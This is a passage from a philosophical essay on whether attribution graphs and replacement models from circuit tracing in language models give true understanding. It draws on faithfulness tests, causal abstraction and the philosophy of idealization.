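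They then compared each earlier feature's influence on a later one, as given by the graph, with the effect of removing the earlier feature, measured as the change in the later one. Across the 20 prompts, the Spearman correlation between influence and effect averaged 0.72. This correlation is 1 if ranking the pairs by influence gives the same order as ranking them by effect, and around 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. In the three examples they plot, few pairs had a large influence and no effect, or little influence and a large effect.

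A correlation of 0.72 means that the graph is a fairly good guide to which features affect which, but a weaker guide to how strong the effects are. If the graph gives influences of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and the measured effects are 0.9, 0.05 and 0.04, the correlation is 1, although the graph gets the proportions badly wrong. The comparison also leaves out signs, so it doesn't show whether a feature that should strengthen another one weakens it instead.

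Some of the agreement may also be automatic. The researchers changed each feature's contribution at its own layer and the next two, a choice they call arbitrary. In many of the pairs, the later feature must read from within this range or just after it, where a direct effect is nearly guaranteed. A separate correlation for pairs connected only through other features would be more informative.

### Making the same change in both models

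The tests described so far compare a graph with the original model. Ameisen and colleagues also ran a more general test, in which they made the same change to the local replacement model and the original model and compared the effects. This measures mechanistic faithfulness more directly, because two systems that work the same way should respond to changes in the same way.

For both the original model and the replacement model, the difference between the internal state with and without the intervention is a vector that shows what the intervention did at a given layer. One layer after the intervention, the two models' vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4.

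For example, the original's vector might be (1, 0) and the local replacement model's (0.8, 0.6). Both have length 1, and their cosine similarity is 0.8, an angle of about 37 degrees. The difference between them is (0.2, −0.6), which has a squared length of 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.4 and so a length of about 0.63. The reported figures are therefore consistent with a replacement model that, after one layer, gets the size of the effect about right but is noticeably off in direction, with an error vector more than 60 percent as long as the effect itself.

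The results depend somewhat on the kind of change. The researchers altered upstream features, added feature encoder vectors to the residual stream, and added random vectors. They regard changes to upstream features as the closest to normal use. For the largest CLT of the small research model, the cosine similarity one layer later ranged from about 0.6 to 0.8 across these methods and the layers tested.

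The two models diverge over later layers. Predictions of an effect's direction get worse gradually, but predictions of its size can be catastrophically wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that frozen normalization causes the errors in size, as in the earlier example of the doubled vector. If so, the graph could still be a useful guide to the direction of distant effects, even where it is useless for their size.

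Larger CLTs did slightly worse on direction and clearly worse on size. They are still better by the usual measures, since they reconstruct the MLP outputs more accurately and their features are easier to interpret. So a researcher who picks the CLT with the lowest reconstruction error may get one that responds a little less like the original model. Similarly, the Jacobians of transcoders seemed to match the original model's less well as the number of features grew.

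Per-layer transcoders had about the same cosine similarity as CLTs. Their squared error was lower after one layer, but errors accumulated slightly faster in the largest ones. If cross-layer shortcuts made the replacement model much less faithful, per-layer transcoders should have done clearly better here, and they did not. But the test averages over many changes, so it could miss a problem with a single prompt, such as the one about Copenhagen, where the shortcut may skip a real step.

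Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that these results seem at odds with the success of their case studies. The gap is probably due in part to the different requirements of the two kinds of test. For the Dallas graph to pass, the original model only had to output "Sacramento". In the comparison of the two models, the local replacement model has to predict thousands of numbers many layers later. The first kind of success is enough for learning which steps matter, but predicting how the original will react to a new change requires the second, which at present can be expected only for the next few layers.

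Neither kind of test covers attention. In the comparison, the researchers freeze the attention patterns of both the original and the local replacement model, so the patterns can't differ. They also freeze them in constrained patching, the technique Lindsey and colleagues use. The system that answered "Sacramento" was therefore presumably the original model with its attention patterns held at the values for Dallas and Texas. Without that restriction, the original might have attended to other words once its internal state changed. Repeating the swap with attention left free would show whether this matters.

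### The replacement model as a model organism

Biologists study model organisms, such as fruit flies and mice, partly to learn about other species, including humans. Šekrst and Geld argue that a replacement model relates to the original model as a model organism relates to the organism people care about. In both cases, researchers study a manageable substitute and apply their conclusions to the target, assuming the two are similar. Philosophers of biology have often questioned that assumption, and Šekrst and Geld say people seldom test it.

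They also write that a CLT counts as faithful if its outputs match the original's, and they criticize this behavioural criterion. Their description fits some of the literature. When Mazur and colleagues applied circuit tracing to the image generator FLUX.1, they replaced all 32 of the MLP layers they studied with transcoders and generated images for 512 prompts, without adding the errors back. The images were qualitatively the same as the original's, so they concluded that the transcoders were "sufficiently faithful for circuit analysis". Similar images are evidence that the transcoders preserve what matters for the picture, but weak evidence about the steps by which the original model produces it.

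But the description is too narrow for Ameisen and colleagues. They treat matching outputs as sufficiency, meaning how much of the behaviour the replacement model can reproduce. They define mechanistic faithfulness separately, as how well the two models' responses to changes agree, and the figures of 0.8 and 0.4 measure this agreement. These measurements are still behavioural in a broad sense, since they compare what two systems do, but they include internal states and altered conditions. They would therefore distinguish many mechanisms that agree on ordinary outputs. For instance, the datapoint feature in Olah's toy model gives the right output at the memorized point but the wrong response to any small change.

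The comparison with model organisms also leaves out an advantage of circuit tracing. A researcher who finds that a gene affects memory in mice usually can't switch the gene off in a human to check, but a circuit tracer can intervene on the original model as often as necessary, on exactly the prompt that the graph describes. On the other hand, biologists have reason to expect similar mechanisms in mice and humans because the two species share ancestors. Researchers trained the replacement model to give MLP outputs similar to the original's, which is a weaker reason to expect the same mechanism.

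Šekrst and Geld accept that interventions provide evidence partly independent of the CLT. The features belong to the CLT, but researchers measure the effect in the original model's output. If the CLT misrepresented the original's computation, it would tend to predict effects that do not appear. They conclude that interventions reduce the problem without removing it, since researchers still use the CLT's features to decide what to manipulate.

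This seems right, but they go too far when they write that the Dallas check would have refuted the explanation if it had been incorrect. It would have refuted some incorrect explanations, such as one on which the "California" features have nothing to do with capitals. Others would have passed, including one that overstates the Texas route's share or gets the order of earlier steps wrong. Šekrst and Geld propose that a check should count only if it can refute the explanation. By that standard, a direct effect inside the patched range doesn't count as a check, but a change in the answer is a good one if the researchers did not need extreme factors to produce it.

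The remaining dependence on the CLT would matter less if a tool without a CLT led to the same conclusion. Šekrst and Geld describe a 2026 case in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied rhyming couplets again, using natural language autoencoders, which translate an internal state into an English description and the description back into a state. At the line break, the description mentioned an intention to end with "rabbit". The researchers changed the word to "mouse", translated both versions back, and added the difference between the resulting states to the model's internal state. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. Results from two quite different surrogates therefore suggest that a state at the line break influences the rhyme. Both surrogates could still be wrong in the same way about what the state represents, and Šekrst and Geld warn that a successful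 intervention of this kind doesn't show whether a state is a belief, a representation of the instructions, or just a tendency towards a certain output.

Checks like these are also hard to do at scale. Each graph takes a great deal of human work on top of the cost of training the CLT, and Šekrst and Geld point out that a commercial model may be used billions of times a day. For most prompts, a graph will therefore remain an untested hypothesis, even if the method that produced it has passed tests on other prompts.

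## What do factive accounts say about such explanations?

Interventions support some of the claims in an attribution graph and leave others untested. On a factive account it matters which of these claims are true, because only a true explanation gives understanding. Much then depends on wording. Someone who says that Claude 3.5 Haiku "passes through Texas to reach Austin" could mean any of these claims:

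- **Texas contributes:** an internal step that represents the state helps to produce "Austin".
- **Texas dominates:** most of the support for "Austin" comes through this step.
- **Only Texas:** the model has no other route from "Dallas" to "Austin".

The swap to California supports the claim that Texas contributes, but it doesn't show whether Texas dominates. The claim that only Texas contributes is probably false, since Lindsey and colleagues conclude that a shortcut exists alongside the two-step route.

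Error nodes make the claims harder to judge. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the "Texas" features supply 6 of the 10 points of support for "Austin". Suppose error nodes supply the other 4. The graph doesn't show whether those 4 points come from information about Texas that the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has no features for, a memorized link from Dallas to Austin, or something unrelated to the choice of state, such as an expectation that a place name comes next. In the first case, the Texas step matters even more than it appears to in the graph.

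### Why require truth?

J. D. Trout's definition is as strict as Strevens's. In a passage that Taylor quotes, Trout calls scientific understanding "the state produced, and only produced, by grasping a true explanation". One reason to insist on truth is that a sense of understanding is easy to get. *Idealizations and Understanding* (Sullivan and Khalifa 2019) cites Trout for the view that this sense closely follows convenience.

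A strict standard is very hard to meet if it applies to a whole graph. An explanation of 20 claims is false if any of them is false. If each claim independently had a 95 percent chance of being true, the chance that all 20 were true would be about 36 percent (0.95^20). The pruned graph for the second acronym prompt had 55 nodes. Factivists therefore either tolerate some falsehood or apply the standard to what a person comes to believe instead of to the graph.

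Kvanvig allows understanding to include falsehoods if they are peripheral. In the Dallas case, the core would presumably be that Texas contributes, while the exact edge weights and the labels of minor features could be wrong. Error nodes would be harmless if they stood for minor details, but a memorized link that supplies 4 out of 10 is hard to call peripheral. Kvanvig's account has no clear rule for such cases. Nawar (2019), in *Veritism refuted?*, calls the distinction between core and periphery influential but hard to draw, and notes that Kvanvig later worried about it. Circuit tracing adds a further difficulty, because researchers can measure the size of an error without knowing whether its content is central.

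### Learning truths from a false theory

Elgin argues that understanding can't be factive because people often improve their understanding by adopting a false theory. In one of her examples, an eight-year-old learns that humans descended from apes. Strictly speaking, humans and the other great apes descended from a common ancestor that was not an ape, but the child still understands evolution better than before.

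Ross (2021), in *The Truth About Better Understanding?*, replies that the improvement comes from true beliefs that the child picks up along with the false one, such as that humans have non-human ancestors and that they changed gradually. He compares this to a man from Espoo who tells a London bartender that he is from Helsinki, the neighboring city. The statement is false, but the bartender learns from it that the man is Finnish and used to cold winters, and might have learned nothing from the true answer, "Espoo".

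Ross then varies the beliefs to see what understanding depends on. In the first case, two children falsely believe that humans descended from apes, but one thinks the change was gradual and the other thinks it happened overnight. The child who thinks it was gradual understands evolution better. In the second case, two children share all the relevant true beliefs, but only one also believes that humans descended from apes. That child doesn't understand evolution any better than the other. Ross concludes that understanding grows only to the extent that true beliefs do.

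A critic could object that the comparison with identical true beliefs is unfair because it stipulates that the child infers nothing new from the false belief, and such inferences are what make the belief useful. Ross answers that being in a position to understand something is different from already understanding it. If the false belief later leads the child to a true one, the child's understanding grows at that point, because of the true belief.

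He treats idealized models the same way. Crows on an island in British Columbia drop whelks from about five metres to break the shells. A biologist's model explains why this height is efficient, but it assumes that all crow flight is horizontal. A reader can learn from the model that five metres is a good compromise between effort and the chance of breaking the shell without noticing the assumption.

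Insa Lawler defends a similar view, on which falsehoods enable understanding without being part of its content. Only the truths that scientists extract from a false model belong to what they understand. Ross reports that Lawler mainly has in mind scientists who know that their model is idealized, but Ross thinks people can also extract truths unwittingly. Greco disagrees with Ross and holds that a scientist who doesn't know about the idealization understands only the representation.

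Lawler and Ross would require the conclusions people draw from the Dallas graph to be true, but would allow the graph itself to be wrong about intermediate steps, labels and weights. If error nodes carry part of the effect, a reader who concludes that Texas contributes still understands something about the answer, but one who concludes that only Texas contributes gains nothing from the extra belief and may stop looking for the shortcut. Ross leaves open whether false beliefs can reduce understanding, but he suspects they do so only by keeping people from believing truths, as would happen here.

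Ross defends the factivity of understanding a subject matter, but circuit tracing aims at understanding why something happened. Someone who wrongly blames an arsonist for a fire may correctly believe that it started at night in the kitchen, but those truths don't explain the fire. Likewise, the truths people extract from the Dallas graph have to include a cause of the answer in order to explain it.

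Taylor objects that the extraction view requires that people can tell their true beliefs from their false ones. If they disagree about whether the crow model's assumption about flight is an idealization, they can't say what they have understood. This is a serious problem for circuit tracing, where people often don't know which parts of a graph are false. Still, the objection shows only that people may not know how much they understand, and they can understand something without knowing how much. Interventions can also help people separate true claims from false ones by testing them one at a time.

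Paulina Sliwa and Christoph Kelp, whom Ross cites, have a stronger reason to care about interventions because they hold that understanding requires knowledge. On their view, someone who draws a true conclusion from an untested graph presumably doesn't understand the model yet, because the belief is true by luck.

### Falsehoods as statements about what makes no difference

Strevens argues that an idealization, read correctly, is a true statement. On his account, an explanation consists of the factors that make a difference to what happened. When a baseball breaks a window, the players' shouts also make the glass vibrate, but only the ball makes a difference to whether the window breaks. Similarly, when physicists set the forces between gas particles to zero, they are stating, correctly, that the forces make no difference to the relation between pressure, volume and temperature, not that the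 forces are absent.

Sullivan and Khalifa use a more accurate equation to show when such a statement is true. The virial equation of state is

PV/NkT = 1 + B/V + C/V² + …

where B corrects for interactions between pairs of particles, C for interactions among three, and so on. The ideal gas law keeps only the 1. Suppose that B is −100 and V is 25,000, in the same units. Then B/V is −0.004, and leaving it out changes the pressure by less than half a percent. If someone compresses the gas to a volume of 500, B/V is −0.2, and the pair interactions alone lower the pressure by 20 percent. The forces then clearly do make a difference.

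Some deliberate simplifications in circuit tracing could be read the same way. Pruning a node would amount to claiming that the node makes no difference to the answer, and freezing attention to claiming that changes in attention make no difference to it. Such claims can be false, but researchers can test them on the original model.

Error nodes fit this reading less well, because nobody left that part of the computation unexplained on the grounds that it was irrelevant. In a passage Ross quotes, Strevens relies on scientists to "know the right way to read idealized models". Circuit tracers have no comparable convention for reading a transcoder's errors.

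Suppose a simplified diagram of the Dallas graph leaves out the error nodes, and we read the omission as a claim that they make no difference. Whether that claim is true depends on what we want to explain. If the "Texas" features add 6 to the score for "Austin", the error nodes add 4, and the strongest rival token scores 5, then "Austin" still wins by 6 to 5 without the error nodes. They make no difference to which token scores highest, though they do affect the probability of "Austin". If the rival scores 7, removing the error nodes changes the top token, so the diagram has left out a difference-maker.

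However, removing one factor at a time can mislead. If the rival has only 3, removing either the features or the error nodes leaves "Austin" ahead, so neither seems to matter. Strevens uses a more elaborate criterion, partly because of such cases.

Ross has some sympathy for this theory but objects that it can't handle falsehoods that name a cause. If humans had descended from apes, that would be a large part of the explanation, so nobody can read the claim as a statement about what makes no difference. The same objection applies to mislabelled features. If the "Texas" features actually stand for a group of Texan cities, the graph's central step has the wrong label, and a claim about what makes no difference can't correct it.

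### Replacing a falsehood with a truth

Moti Mizrahi treats the ideal gas law as true by limiting what it covers. Nawar quotes Mizrahi as saying that the law tells "a partial, true story about the behaviour of certain gases under specified conditions".

Elgin objects that explicitly restricting a law to certain cases suggests to listeners that it is no help elsewhere. Snell's law of refraction, for example, holds strictly only for materials with the same optical properties in every direction, but it is often nearly right for others. Nawar replies that speakers can easily cancel this suggestion by adding that the law is a good rule of thumb in other cases. He also thinks such suggestions affect how people communicate their understanding but not what they have grasped.

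Nawar goes further and argues that for each of these useful falsehoods there is a truth that can replace it. Instead of accepting that gas molecules have no size, a physicist can accept that they have a size that is irrelevant under certain conditions. The physicist can then do the same calculations while recognizing that the zero-size assumption is an idealization.

For the Dallas prompt, the corresponding truth would be that a step representing the state contributes to the output "Austin". If error nodes also contributed a lot, this partial explanation would still be true, but it would mislead anyone who took it to be complete.

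But the true version is only as useful as its list of conditions. Researchers who trace circuits usually can't tell which other prompts activate the route through Texas, so the only condition they can state is "on this prompt and the few variants that we tried".

Nawar also points out that chemists often describe the gas law as a limiting law, true as the pressure approaches zero. The local replacement model is exact on its own prompt, but it has no such limit, because its predictions about small changes can be wrong by a constant proportion. In the earlier example, the line has slope 5 where the curve has slope 6, so it understates the effect of even the smallest change by about a sixth.

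If some falsehoods are indispensable, Nawar falls back on Jonathan Cohen's distinction between belief and acceptance. Accepting a claim means using it as a premise for some purpose, whether or not one thinks it is true. A researcher can accept a graph while designing an experiment and believe only what the experiment confirms. Elgin also recommends accepting useful falsehoods, so this fallback defends veritism rather than the factivity of understanding. Veritism is the view that truth, or a state such as knowledge that requires truth, is what ultimately matters in inquiry, and it allows false claims as a means of reaching true ones.

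Nawar admits that veritists still need an account of how close a false claim is to the truth. If the Shard in London is 310 metres high, someone who believes it is 305 metres high is only slightly wrong. It is harder to say how close an attribution graph is to a network.

### Falsehood as a convenience

Sullivan and Khalifa agree that idealizations help scientists but deny that the false part contributes to understanding. They reinterpret the standard examples in three steps:

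1. **Downplaying:** the falsehood only makes calculations easier or some feature more noticeable.
2. **De-idealizing:** scientists could reach the same truths without the falsehood, although with more effort.
3. **Demythologizing:** only the parts of the idealization that come close to the more accurate account provide those truths.

For the ideal gas law, the more accurate account is the virial equation, which shows that the effects of molecular interactions become negligible at low density. The false assumption that molecules don't interact gives the right result only because the accurate calculation gives the same result.

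An obvious objection is that, without the idealization, people might never have noticed that the interactions are irrelevant. Sullivan and Khalifa respond by imagining people who can recognize that Einstein's IQ has no effect on gases only by pretending that gas particles are sentient beings who have banished Einstein. The fantasy leads these people to a truth, but it seems wrong to say it has any value for understanding gases.

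Sullivan and Khalifa also suspect that defenders of idealization confuse two kinds of understanding. One can grasp the content of a model, which they call its legibility, without understanding the phenomenon, since many crackpot models are legible. An attribution graph can likewise be legible without giving understanding of the network it describes. Sullivan and Khalifa claim that the known examples allow their reading and that those who disagree need to find better ones, but they don't claim to have proved that falsehoods never contribute to understanding.

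In the Dallas case, the graph makes the path through Texas easy to notice. To de-idealize it, researchers would have to reach the same conclusion without the CLT. For instance, they could copy some of the original model's activations from the Oakland prompt into the Dallas prompt. This would carry over every difference between the prompts at that point, including the city, so they would need many comparisons to isolate the effect of the state. But it would also carry over whatever the features had missed, so it could show that the step through Texas matters even if the "Texas" features supply only 6 out of 10. If the result agreed with the graph, the CLT would have been convenient but in principle unnecessary.

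This works for single claims but not for whole graphs. Physicists can get closer to the truth by adding terms to the virial equation. Adding features to a CLT can reduce its reconstruction error, but Ameisen and colleagues found that larger CLTs predicted the effects of interventions somewhat less well. The only fully accurate account of the network is the list of its multiplications, which nobody can follow.

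Sullivan and Khalifa also insist that claims about actual causes need empirical evidence. Thomas Schelling's checkerboard model shows that a city can become segregated even if each resident wants only 30 percent of their neighbours to be of their own type. If surveys and other data showed that such preferences played no part in real segregation, the model would not have identified an actual cause, though it would still be true that segregation could arise this way. Similarly, an untested graph supports a true claim about how a network could get from Dallas to Austin, but the claim that Claude 3.5 Haiku does so depends on the interventions.

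### Matching an explanation inside the network

Interpretability researchers have proposed their own standards of truth for explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a trained network contains an implicit explanation of its own behaviour, consisting of its internal computations and the representations they work on. They call the idealized form of this the "ur-explanation". An explanation has explanatory faithfulness to the extent that it matches the ur-explanation, whereas behavioural faithfulness only requires the same outputs as the network.

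Under their formal definition, the intermediate activations s_i that the explanation gives for each layer i should closely match the network's actual activations x_i on inputs from a chosen dataset.

Taken literally, this definition admits explanations it should exclude. The local replacement model would match at every layer even if its features were useless, and the CLT for Lange and colleagues' toy network matched both layers while skipping a step. Elsewhere in the paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi set a stronger condition that would exclude both, requiring the causal structure of the explanation to be faithful at each stage.

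They also say that a mechanistic explanation traces a continuous causal chain without unexplained gaps. An error node is such a gap, so a graph with error nodes between "Dallas" and "Austin" isn't a complete mechanistic explanation, even if "Texas contributes" is true of the network. How much this matters depends on the purpose, since Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that researchers can interpret a network only at a chosen level of precision. A gap of 4 out of 10 may be acceptable to someone who wants to steer the model roughly, but not to someone who wants a guarantee that it is safe.

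Their standard also depends on there being something definite to match, and they argue that the ur-explanation is unique. Uniqueness is hard to reconcile with the tens of thousands of readings that Méloux and colleagues found for one tiny network, unless the ur-explanation has to meet stricter conditions than those readings did.

### Causal abstraction

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, define what it takes for a simple account to be true of a complicated network. They treat both as causal models, which are sets of variables with rules that determine each variable from others. An alignment then links groups of variables in the network to variables in the simple account. Three operations are enough to build any alignment:

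- **Marginalization** leaves variables out.
- **Variable merge** combines several variables into one.
- **Value merge** treats different values of a variable as the same value.

A simple account of the Dallas case might have only three variables: city → state → answer. Researchers would leave out most of the network, combine the neurons that carry information about the state into one variable, and treat the activation patterns for Dallas, Houston and El Paso as the single value "Texas". In practice, this information is usually spread over neurons that also do other things, so Geiger and colleagues extend the theory to variables that share neurons.

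The account is an exact abstraction if two procedures always give the same result. In one, researchers intervene on the network and translate the outcome into the account's terms. In the other, they translate the intervention first and carry it out in the account. For example, if changing the state from Texas to California in the account gives "Sacramento", the corresponding change in the network must also give "Sacramento".

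A coarse claim can be literally true while a finer one is false. The claim that the answer depends on a step representing the state is true if the network responds as the account predicts. Leaving out the neurons doesn't make that claim merely approximate. A more detailed claim about the same step, such as that one feature passes on 40 percent of the effect, may still be false.

Coarse claims can even be better explanations than detailed ones. Geiger and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird has learned to peck at anything red. If it pecks at a crimson target, it would be misleading to say it pecked because the target was crimson, since it would have pecked at a scarlet one too.

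Exact abstraction either holds or fails, so Geiger and colleagues also define a graded version, which they use to make sense of degrees of faithfulness:

S_(I∼P) [ Sim( τ(M_I), M*_(ω(I)) ) ]

Here M_I is the state of the network after an intervention I, and τ translates it into the terms of the account. M*_(ω(I)) is the state of the account after the corresponding intervention ω(I). Sim measures the distance or similarity between the two. P determines how often each intervention occurs, and S summarizes the results, for instance as an average.

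They illustrate this with addition. Suppose a system adds two whole numbers, and a simpler account rounds both down to a multiple of ten before adding them. For 12 and 15, the true sum is 27, which rounds down to 20, and the account also gives 10 + 10 = 20. For 17 and 15, the true sum is 32, which rounds down to 30, but the account still gives 20. It is off by 10 whenever the last digits add up to 10 or more, which happens for 45 of the 100 combinations of last digits, so the average error is 4.5. A related definition by Beckers and colleagues uses the maximum error, which would be 10, instead of the average.

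The definition provides the kind of measure of closeness to the truth that Nawar says veritists still need to provide, at least for causal models. But it allows many such measures, and the same account can be close to the truth by one and far from it by another. Someone who reports that an explanation is 90 percent faithful therefore also has to say which interventions and which similarity measure the figure is based on.

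For neural networks, Geiger and colleagues describe a measure called interchange intervention accuracy. Researchers run the network on one input but set some internal variables to the values they would have on another. The accuracy is the share of these swaps after which the network's output matches the account's prediction. With one city for each of the 50 U.S. states, there are 50 × 49 = 2,450 possible swaps between different cities. If the network named the predicted capital in 2,205 of them, the accuracy would be 90 percent. The California experiment resembles one such swap, except that Lindsey and colleagues pushed features up and down instead of copying exact values from the Oakland prompt.

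### What a coarse claim gives up

Even an accuracy of 100 percent doesn't show that the account includes every route. Suppose, as before, that the state step adds 3 to the logit of the right capital, and a memorized link from the city adds 2:

| Situation | "Austin" | "Sacramento" |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas prompt | 5 | 0 |
| Dallas prompt with the state step from the Oakland prompt | 2 | 3 |
| Oakland prompt | 0 | 5 |

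After the swap, the network answers "Sacramento", as the city → state → answer account predicts. If every city worked like this, all 2,450 swaps would succeed, even though the account leaves out the memorized link.

Researchers can detect the link by comparing logits instead of answers. Geiger and colleagues show that mediation analysis, a standard method for dividing an effect among routes, is a special case of causal abstraction. Changing Dallas to Oakland turns a 5-point lead for "Austin" into a 5-point deficit, a total effect of 10 points. The effect that runs through the state step turns the same lead into a 1-point deficit, a change of 6 points. So "Texas contributes" and "Texas dominates" are both true, since the state step accounts for 60 percent of the total effect, but "only Texas" is false.

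Error nodes make the 60 percent uncertain again. Suppose researchers swap only the state features and get the middle row of the table. The 2 points that remain for "Austin" may come from the memorized link or from information about Texas that the features missed and the swap left in place. In the second case, the true share of the state step is higher than 60 percent. "Texas contributes" is true either way, but "only Texas" might now be true as well.

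A factivist can therefore usually keep an explanation true by making it less detailed. But someone who knows only that Texas contributes doesn't know how the model gets from Dallas to Texas, which parts of the network are responsible, or how much of the effect takes another route. They also have no basis for predicting what the model will do when the Texas step is only slightly weaker than usual. Skow's demanding kind of understanding requires these details, and attribution graphs are meant to provide them.

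The coarsest account has only two variables, input and output. Geiger and colleagues show that LIME, a popular method that imitates a network's behaviour around one input with a simpler model, measures its success with a graded abstraction of this kind. Such an account can be true of everything the network does on those inputs and still contain no information about how the network does it. Each intermediate step that researchers add makes the account more informative but could itself be false, so each step needs its own test on the original model.

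## What do non-factive accounts say?

A factivist can keep an explanation of "Austin" true by leaving out the details that might be false, but those details are the reason for building an attribution graph. Non-factivists would let people keep more of the graph, because they think false claims can be part of what gives a person understanding if the claims serve a useful purpose. None of them accepts every falsehood, so their accounts differ mainly in what they require in place of truth.

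### Understanding as a network of commitments

Elgin argues in *Models in Scientific Understanding* that to understand a topic is to endorse a systematic network of commitments about it. The network must be in reflective equilibrium, "grounded in fact" and "duly responsive to evidence", and it must support nontrivial inferences, arguments and perhaps actions.

People reach reflective equilibrium by correcting their commitments until they fit together. In a review of Elgin's book *True Enough*, Colombo describes this as the work of a community that keeps rejecting, revising and adding to parts of an account. The mislabelled arithmetic feature is a small example. The label "sums that end in 5" was inconsistent with the test results and the standard that a label should fit all the inputs it covers, so the label had to change.

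Some commitments are neither true nor false. In the 3:16 AM interview *Understanding in Science and Elsewhere*, Elgin mentions standards for how many data points a study needs. The rule that a pruned graph should keep about 80 percent of the influence is a commitment of this kind.

Elgin's *True Enough* (2017) treats such a network as something to be accepted or rejected as a whole. People accept the claims of the kinetic theory of gases because the theory is acceptable overall, rather than accepting the theory because they have already accepted each claim. Elgin argues against the thesis that all or most of the propositional commitments in a genuine understanding are true, a formulation that Ross quotes.

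Elgin therefore asks for acceptance instead of belief, using the same distinction from Cohen that Nawar uses. In a passage Gordon quotes in *Elgin on understanding* (2019), she adds that people can also accept something as a norm or a rule of inference, as long as their aims are cognitive. In this sense, a researcher can accept that attention stays fixed when she alters a feature, and calculate accordingly, without believing it.

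Gordon tests this with Stella, a creationist who teaches graduate seminars on evolution. Stella thinks the theory is false, but her colleagues admire her grasp of it, and she seems to understand evolution. She relies on the theory only in the classroom, so it is doubtful that she accepts it even in Elgin's sense. One could say that she understands the theory but not the living things it describes. Gordon finds that answer incomplete because Stella's grasp is much better founded than an astrologer's.

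### What would a graph have to exemplify?

Elgin (2022), in *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*, argues that some models are useful because they are inaccurate. These models exemplify features they share with their targets, which means they have those features and make them easy to notice. A paint sample, for example, exemplifies its colour but not its size, which the buyer ignores. Diagrams of the Earth's orbit usually show a long, narrow ellipse, although the real orbit is nearly circular. The diagrams exemplify being elliptical but not their exact proportions, so a reader who takes the proportions literally has misread them.

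She adopts three steps from the philosopher R.I.G. Hughes, and they fit the Dallas graph fairly well:

1. Denotation: the graph stands for what Claude 3.5 Haiku computes on the Dallas prompt.
2. Demonstration: the reader reasons within the graph. The "Texas" features lie between "Dallas" and "Austin", so replacing them with "California" features should produce "Sacramento".
3. Interpretation: the reader attributes some of the results to the original model, for instance that the answer depends on a step for the state. The reader doesn't attribute everything, such as the fixed attention pattern.

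For the graph to exemplify a step through Texas, both the graph and the original model must have such a step, just as a paint sample must be the same colour as the paint. Anyone can check the graph for the step, but getting evidence about the original model required the swap.

Interpreting a graph is difficult because there is no settled convention for it. People who use orbit diagrams know not to measure the ellipse. But in the graph for the Copenhagen prompt, early features write directly to much later layers, and it isn't clear whether the graph exemplifies the length of the path. If it does, the graph may well be wrong about the original model. If it doesn't, the graph could still be fine, but readers can't use it to learn how many steps the original model takes.

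Elgin also argues that people often should leave details out, even if they could handle them. Her example is a model of water dripping from a tap. Just before a drop breaks off, the model treats the water as a vertical line and ignores gravity. The philosopher Angela Potochnik describes this model and stresses that nobody could do the full calculation. Elgin answers that someone who could do it would still miss that gravity is irrelevant at that point and that different liquids therefore break in the same shape.

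This helps to explain what an attribution graph adds to a complete printout of the multiplications behind "DAG". A reader who could follow the printout might still not notice that each of three words supplies one letter. But the drop model is valuable largely because it covers many liquids, whereas an attribution graph covers a single prompt. Researchers have to compare graphs for many prompts to find out whether the language model generally handles acronyms this way.

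Elgin requires a useful falsehood to misrepresent its target on purpose and to give access to it non-accidentally. Freezing attention, pruning and grouping features are all deliberate. Reconstruction errors are a harder case. They are a by-product of the sparsity penalty, which researchers chose because a readable graph needs few features, but the penalty doesn't steer the errors towards things irrelevant to the answer. So her argument supports the decision to use few features, but it doesn't justify the particular errors that result.

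### The false step in the gas derivation

Doyle and colleagues give the most exact statement of non-factivism. It is true, they say, if there is some claim p and some thing x that meet three conditions:

- p is false.
- p provides understanding of x.
- Neither dropping p nor replacing it with something more accurate would give a better understanding of x.

They call the last one the Parity Condition, which requires the falsehood to do at least as well as a more accurate claim.

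Their example is the ideal gas law, and they complain that earlier writers confused the law with the assumptions behind it. Physicists want to understand the law, and they do so through its derivation. The false step in the derivation splits the sum over states into one factor per particle by assuming that the particles don't interact.

Two particles in a box with 3 cells show why this step matters. If the particles don't interact, they can share a cell, and there are 3 × 3 = 9 arrangements. Doubling the box to 6 cells gives 36, four times as many, so the number grows with the square of the volume, as the derivation requires. If the particles can't share a cell, there are 3 × 2 = 6 arrangements in the small box and 6 × 5 = 30 in the large one, five times as many, so the number no longer grows with the square of the volume. In a box with 3,000 cells, however, doubling the volume multiplies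 the arrangements by about 4.0007, so the false assumption causes very little error in a thin gas.

Without the assumption that particles do not interact, the derivation cannot get past the sum. Doyle and colleagues list four benefits of the assumption: it simplifies the calculation, makes it obvious that interactions are irrelevant, helps to explain the law, and can be reused in new models. Physicists even apply it to liquid helium, whose particles interact strongly. The resulting model correctly predicts that helium becomes a superfluid, a liquid that flows without friction. It puts the transition at 3.3 kelvin, about 50 percent above the true figure of 2.17.

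An obvious reply is that physicists could derive the law from the virial equation, in which the terms for interactions become tiny at large volumes. Doyle and colleagues answer that this derivation also needs an idealization, because the volume and the number of particles have to go to infinity. The derivation explains better why interactions don't matter but takes more calculation, so they don't consider either approach clearly better. Not all four of them accept the argument for non-factivism, and one of them, Khalifa, defended the opposite view with Sullivan in the same year. They agree only that it is the best argument for non-factivism that can be made from the ideal gas law.

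The closest counterpart to this false step in circuit tracing is frozen attention. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the edge from "Digital" to "say D" was 4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.2, where 0.5 is the attention weight. If attention could change and another feature raised the weight to 0.75, the contribution would be 4 × 0.75 × 0.6 = 1.8. The extra 0.6 depends on both features together, so it doesn't belong on the edge from either one. Freezing removes such joint effects, much as the gas derivation removes interactions between particles. Without freezing, a feature's input would no longer be a sum of separate edges, and researchers couldn't draw this kind of graph.

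So dropping the assumption would not by itself improve understanding. A more accurate replacement might, depending on the prompt. For "Aunt Sally", a graph that also explained attention would clearly be better, and freezing attention fails the Parity Condition there. For Dallas, the two graphs might be equally good. A wrong label fails the condition whatever the prompt. If the "Texas" features stand for a group of Texan cities, correcting the label improves understanding and has no drawback.

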